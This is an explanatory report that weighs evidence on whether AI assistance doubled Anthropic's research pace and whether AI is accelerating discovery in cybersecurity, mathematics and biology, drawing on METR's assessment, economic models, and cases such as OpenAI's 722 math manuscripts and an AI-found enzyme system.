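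A jump could still account for part of the rise. dprkay found that METR's data fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to start helping with research raised the estimate to 1.69 times. The difference between a jump and a faster pace matters for forecasts because a company that gains several points from one unusually large model can't count on the same gain every year.

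Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that such a jump could have come from an unusually large training run. Leaked information described Mythos Preview as the first of a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic trained it with more compute than the company's trend would predict, progress could slow again once compute returns to that trend. The article also warns that Anthropic may tune its models to its own internal benchmarks, which would inflate its index compared with Epoch AI's. METR raised the opposite possibility, and it is impossible to tell from public data which company tunes more.

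METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. dprkay points out that this might only mean that training compute has not been doubling faster than before, which would still allow for one large training run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. That makes a general surge in compute less likely, but the Mythos models could easily be exceptions.

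Newer results show that the faster pace has lasted, with no clear sign of a further acceleration. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes that on 4 December Anthropic mentioned an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. In reply, a commenter calculated that a model continuing the pace from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reached about 185 in mid-November, close to the internal model's score.

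### METR's guess about AI's share

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus on what caused the acceleration.

The researchers METR interviewed gave different explanations. One said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but with AI they try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic removed the description of it from the published version. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

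Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of research, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say it had relied on this evidence but could not reveal it, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

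Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the company's research.

### What a doubling implies for researchers

Ajeya Cotra calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

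Effective compute depends on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and AI assistance speeds up only the second. Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, which is consistent with METR's statement. If better methods normally provide half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If they normally provide two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the acceleration may be smaller than a doubling and AI may not have caused all of it.

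Cotra converts software progress into labour using a Cobb–Douglas function that gives research labour and experiment compute equal weight, and she assumes that experiment compute grows no faster than before. Doubling software progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Redwood Research's labour exponent of 0.55 would lower the range to 3.5 to 7.4 times. If a shortage of chips limits researchers more severely, as with ρ at −0.4, the range is about 5 to 22 times.

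The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. At twice the pace, the company uses up the easier ideas twice as quickly, but its human staff still grows at about the old rate. AI therefore has to add more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the labour uplift may have to be about 10. She again assumes that faster growth in experiment compute has not made up the difference, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring more people, however many it hired.

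The calculation shows that even a modest acceleration requires a large labour uplift if labour is the only input that changed. It is less convincing as an estimate of the actual uplift. Kwa's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was about 2.5, so an uplift of 10 would mean a fourfold rise within about half a year. That is possible, since Anthropic's internal models improved greatly and staff were informally reporting an uplift of 12 by October. But Anthropic may also have given its researchers more chips. If labour and experiment compute both double, software progress doubles, and an uplift of 2 to 3 is enough for Cotra's first two steps.

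### More computing power for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is probably what happened. When AI lets each researcher test more ideas, chips for experiments become more valuable, so a sensible company gets more of them. His model is the one Redwood Research used:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

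If AI doubles research labour and the price of extra compute stays the same, Anthropic gets the best return by doubling experiment compute as well. The extra labour makes software progress 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, and the extra compute multiplies that by 1.37, so the speed of progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%.

Tadepalli applies this division to the 80% that METR credits to AI. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's own share falls to 44%, extra experiment compute accounts for 36%, and the remaining 20% comes from something else. With progress 1.9 times as fast overall, AI's additional labour alone would have made it about 1.4 times as fast.

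This argument concerns experiment compute, so METR's statement about training compute does not rebut it. METR's interviews give him some support. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another said that coding was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute. METR also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can keep adding experiment compute.

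The main weakness in his argument is that he infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Experiment compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than it had before October 2025, and no public data show that it did.

The assumption of a constant price is also doubtful, as Tadepalli acknowledges. Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and customers. If each extra chip costs more than the last, the company will add less compute, and AI's share of the joint effect will be larger. But for that share to reach 80%, costs would have to rise very steeply, with each doubling of compute making further compute about 2.5 times as expensive. The share would also reach 80% if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds implausible for a company that constantly reviews how it uses its chips.

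The result depends heavily on the exponents. AI would account for 72% of the acceleration if labour's exponent were 0.9, but only 27% if it were a third. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. Under Cobb–Douglas, this suggests a labour exponent below one half, which would make AI's share even smaller than he calculates.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made them easier to write, then without AI the company would have lost the benefit of both the extra labour and the extra compute. In that sense, AI could still have caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli's division shows how much smaller the acceleration would have been if experiment compute had kept growing at its old rate. This figure is more relevant to a software intelligence explosion, in which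 the supply of chips does not grow. It also matters for policy, because if much of the speed-up requires more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, governments could slow AI research by restricting chips.

### Reasoning training that arrived late

The other rival explanation is that Anthropic caught up with an advance OpenAI had already made. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments by a pseudonymous writer, sets out this explanation.

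AI progress has already sped up once, in 2024, when companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason step by step. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that progress sped up by 90%.

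When nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, the 2024 acceleration appeared only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled. Much as with OpenAI, their scores followed one straight line before the change and a steeper one afterwards. Nobody had credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. If reasoning training can double a company's pace without coding agents, the simplest explanation for Anthropic's doubling may be that it mastered the same training a year later.

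The pace of the whole industry fits this account. According to nostalgebraist, each company's pace has doubled only once, and Anthropic took the lead because its pace was slightly higher to begin with. If reasoning training had doubled the pace in 2024 and coding agents had doubled it again in 2025, the best models would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and nostalgebraist says they are not.

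The kinds of tasks that improved are also consistent with reasoning training as a cause. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's finding is also about well-specified tasks. METR thinks factors other than AI were important at the start, and a late gain from reasoning training could be one of them.

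However, Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation requires the training to have become large or effective enough only in late 2025. Anthropic may also have had much of the benefit already, because at its old rate in METR's data, about 15 points a year, it was improving roughly as fast as the industry's best models did once they could reason, and far faster than models without reasoning. This comparison is rough, because AECI and Epoch AI's index use different sets of benchmarks and their points may not be the same size.

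METR's statement about training compute does not rule out nostalgebraist's explanation either. A company can move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning without making its total compute grow faster, and it can improve its practice tasks without using more compute. METR did see Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still judged that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. That judgment deserves some weight, but METR could not publish its reasons.

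The steady pace since late 2025 does not favour either side. OpenAI's faster pace lasted well over a year after its own change, so nostalgebraist would expect a long straight line. On Cotra's account, the line could stay straight because a growing labour uplift is offsetting the growing difficulty of research. A line that kept getting steeper would be better evidence for AI assistance. dprkay suspects that this has begun, with an acceleration of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 now, but says it could be noise.

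Reasoning training is therefore a good candidate for what started Anthropic's acceleration. The public evidence is too weak to show whether it also explains the pace in late 2026.

### Whether other companies show the same pattern

If coding agents doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should eventually speed up a second time, because its researchers also use agents heavily. Epoch AI's public scores give a rough test. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had 166 by mid-September 2026. Scores rose about 15 points a year in both periods, with no sign of a second acceleration by then. OpenAI has released stronger models since, which would raise the later rate.

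September may also have been too early for the effect to appear. Agents at OpenAI first worked more hours than people in June 2026, and a new model takes months to develop and train. Public scores also leave out unreleased models, which noticeably changed the estimate for Anthropic.

OpenAI said in September that agents were meaningfully speeding up its research, but that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than its measures of agent use. On 18 November it published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which includes OpenAI's own version of the ECI. This index has the same weakness as AECI, because the company chooses the benchmarks. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so there is much less evidence about whether the recent acceleration extends to the rest of the industry.

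### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The cause of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy as well as for forecasts. The version in force since July 2026 sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold. Overall progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

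In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer captured further improvement. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below 2 for the speedup. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

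METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

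That reading is reasonable but not certain. The policy compares current progress with the fastest earlier rate, and METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. The condition about causes can also be read in two ways. If only the part due to AI counts, the acceleration is about 1.7 by METR's figures and about 1.4 by Tadepalli's division. If the whole acceleration counts as long as AI plausibly caused most of it, the figure is 1.9, very close to the threshold of 2. Given an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, Anthropic cannot say with any confidence whether the acceleration is above or below 2.

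### Data that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could test the rival explanations with figures it already has, if it published them month by month from early 2024:

| Data | If reasoning training was the main cause | If experiment compute was the main cause | If AI's labour was the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for reinforcement learning | A sharp rise in late 2025 | No unusual change | No unusual change |
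| Compute for experiments | Growth at the old rate | Much faster growth since late 2025 | Growth at the old rate |
| Quality of pre-training for a given amount of compute | Improvement at the old rate | Faster improvement | Faster improvement |

The figures for experiment compute would test Tadepalli's argument most directly. Anthropic's September measurements included how it divides its compute, but only at one point in time. METR had planned to check the split between safety and capabilities research, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Even a full series of figures over time would need careful interpretation, since AI may have increased experiment compute by making more experiments worth running.

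The best test of nostalgebraist's explanation would be pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. If reasoning training caused the whole acceleration, the loss should have kept falling at its old rate. OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). But loss also falls when a company trains a larger model. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, outsiders would need the training compute for each point on the curve, including those for the Mythos models. The compute figures would also show whether one unusually large run caused a jump.

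These data could rule out an explanation more easily than they could confirm METR's 80%, because hiring, better practice tasks and AI assistance could all improve a company's methods at the same time. To measure AI's share of the improvement directly, Anthropic would have to run a randomised trial that withheld its newest models from some research teams.

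## Whether more research output means faster science

Even if AI is speeding up AI research, it may not be speeding up other fields. Forecasts of broadly superhuman AI assume that the gains will spread, so that AI able to outdo the best AI researchers will soon outdo the best biologists and engineers too. Many scientists already use AI, so one test of that assumption is whether discoveries in their fields are coming faster.

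### Discovery rates in three areas

In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted 22 public records of discoveries and looked for a change of pace around January 2026. They counted any advance in public knowledge, whether or not AI contributed. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest acceleration was in cybersecurity, where a discovery is a flaw in software that an attacker could use.

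| Software | Flaws published in 2025 | Flaws published in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a tool for transferring data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 OpenSSL flaws. Only about 1% of Microsoft's flaws had any sign of AI involvement, so the records don't show how much of that rise AI caused.

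Many of the extra flaws were minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws that AI apparently found, 12 were rated low severity. But serious flaws increased too. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck, a security firm cited by METR. Published flaws rose by 45%. Attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, so the gap may close. For now, a count of published flaws probably overstates how much has changed in practice.

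METR found that mathematics has probably sped up, though the change is hard to measure. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, compared with 377 in January, but the number of papers is a poor measure of their value. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide, though most are short. Across five such lists, METR found three problems that AI had helped to solve in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. In a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, it found no AI solutions and no speed-up. Solutions to the many problems posed by Paul Erdős have become more frequent, but METR cannot explain why the rise began in 2024, and the dates are unreliable.

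The mathematics results were soon out of date. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September by proving that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area closest to AI research. It tracked seven records, including the NanoGPT speedrun and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate has not changed recently. In a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, an AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, but people had made improvements of that size before.

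METR calls this somewhat puzzling. In January 2026, researchers using a simple model improved the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried. One possible explanation is that companies have spent heavily on finding software flaws. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of AI use for finding and fixing them. AI may also be less suited to some kinds of discovery, or companies may be keeping their discoveries secret.

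Secrecy is especially plausible for AI training methods. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing frontier AI, so outsiders may get less from it than the company's own researchers do. Only two of the seven records, NanoGPT and the image classifier, involve training AI models. These records are therefore weak evidence against the acceleration that METR later found inside Anthropic. But results in all seven areas are fairly easy to check, so their steady pace suggests that easy checking alone does not speed up discovery.

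### Time saved and hypotheses waiting

Most science has no public measure of progress, so *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, includes a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Respondents said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and that they spent most of that time on more research.

In a 40-hour week, that means doing work that would otherwise take about 47 hours, a labour uplift of roughly 1.2. This is well below Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's researchers and may still be too high, because it relies on self-reports.

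About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory used to come up with ten hypotheses a month and test them all. With AI, it comes up with 15 and tests 11. Its backlog grows by four a month, and if the hypotheses are equally good, it learns only 10% more. It would learn more if AI could pick out the 11 most promising ones. Where backlogs shrank, scientists must have been testing hypotheses faster than they came up with new ones, perhaps because they could run the tests on a computer.

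The scientists also reported spending a lot of time checking AI's output, and a shift towards safer questions. If AI leads people to choose work that is likely to succeed but matters less, counting the hours saved will overstate the gain to science.

How scientists use AI helps to explain the backlog. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, but reading faster does not shorten an experiment. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often by helping them finish research tasks faster. However, they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

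Stanford HAI's yearly review of AI (2026) likewise describes experimental validation as expensive and slow. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

### Mathematics: 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so the model made reportable progress on about one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026) reports in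 *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, though about 45% of the 722 manuscripts did.

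Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, explains that someone still has to check a theorem's statement after Lean has checked its proof. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the theorem stated in the code, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the theorem is false if written for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept this version as a meaningful statement, though it will reject any attempted proof.

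For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

Even so, checking is getting much faster. In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof eventually ran to more than 500 pages and was not formally verified until November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In May, Meta's attempt to turn 26 textbooks into checkable code was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable code, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. AI is therefore removing much of the checking bottleneck that its own output creates.

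It has done less to help people use the results. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote that OpenAI's release contains "astonishing and important mathematics" but that most of the explanations are impenetrable. The seven, who all have long experience of formal proofs, argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it.

Avigad and colleagues give an example from February, when the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise sphere-packing results that another team was already working on. That team found that cleaning up the AI's code was more trouble than starting again with AI's help, so they threw the code away. By contrast, Avigad and colleagues consider OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function well done, and mathematicians have built on both.

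Poor explanations slow mathematics down more when people build on earlier results than when AI systems do. People have to understand a proof to see where else its methods might work. An AI system can use a checked theorem to prove others even if nobody understands it, so results could keep coming while human understanding falls behind.

### Biology: 21 hours to find, weeks without a function

The Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute over credit because outside mathematicians had unpublished work on the same problem. The dispute did not prevent anyone from checking the proof. An AI discovery in biology the same month raised similar questions about credit, but its significance was much harder to establish.

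Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that the company's agents found the system with only high-level direction from its scientists. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026), about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 genetic sequences in 21 hours. They were studying reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that biologists use in many laboratory tools.

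Ordinary search programs sort DNA sequences by features people chose in advance, so they miss anything unexpected. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* how Claude read the DNA directly and noticed a row of unusual repeats, each about 200 letters long, beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase. The genes belong to very large viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

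The resemblance doesn't show what the system does. In laboratory tests, the repeats were very active during infection and appeared as separate units, which suggests that a set of different RNAs directs the enzyme. On 8 October, two weeks after the announcement, Perfil reported that Anthropic was still trying to work out the system's function.

By then, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had said that the finding matched unpublished work his team had shared with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested,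 according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

The Copenhagen researchers say they had studied these structures since 2022. If so, biologists had known of the system for about four years without publishing what it does, and finding it was not the slow part. If a person needed three months to find such a system and two years to establish its function, cutting the search to 21 hours would shorten the project from 27 months to about 24, making the project only about 1.1 times as fast.

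Some parts of biology can rely less on slow testing. Stanford HAI finds that AI's clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields that already have good data infrastructure, including structural biology, where AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Where scientists have collected enough reliable measurements, a prediction can replace some experiments. But those measurements came from earlier experiments, and no comparable data exist for a system that nobody has studied before.

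### Where AI research falls

AI's output becomes accepted knowledge fastest when an easy test can settle whether a result is right. A working attack proves that a software flaw exists, and the proof assistant Lean can confirm a proof of a correctly stated theorem. But a pattern in DNA may have several explanations, and it takes experiments to rule out the wrong ones. Once a result is confirmed, the pace depends on how soon people can use it. Software developers can fix a flaw without a new theory of security, whereas mathematicians have to work through an unfamiliar proof before they can extend its ideas.

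In most AI research, researchers can test and use new results fairly quickly. METR (2026) reported in June that where progress is easy to verify, as in optimisation, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Small tests of training methods often take only days, and a company can adopt the better method at once, so the time needed to adopt new results slows AI research less than it slows mathematics.

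The largest training runs, which small tests cannot always replace, are slower than small experiments, and so is judging whether a higher benchmark score means a more useful system. As AI makes small experiments easier to run, these slower checks will take up a larger share of the work.

AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while much of science does not. That would not by itself rule out AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, since an AI system could become the best designer of biology experiments before anyone had run many of them. However, companies would find it harder to train and test AI on that skill than on coding.

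Such a system would not be enough to produce the very rapid scientific progress that some forecasts predict. Better-designed experiments would let each laboratory learn more, but they would still take time. To fit a decade of biology into a year, people or robots would have to run many more experiments at once, and some, such as studies of ageing, would still take years.
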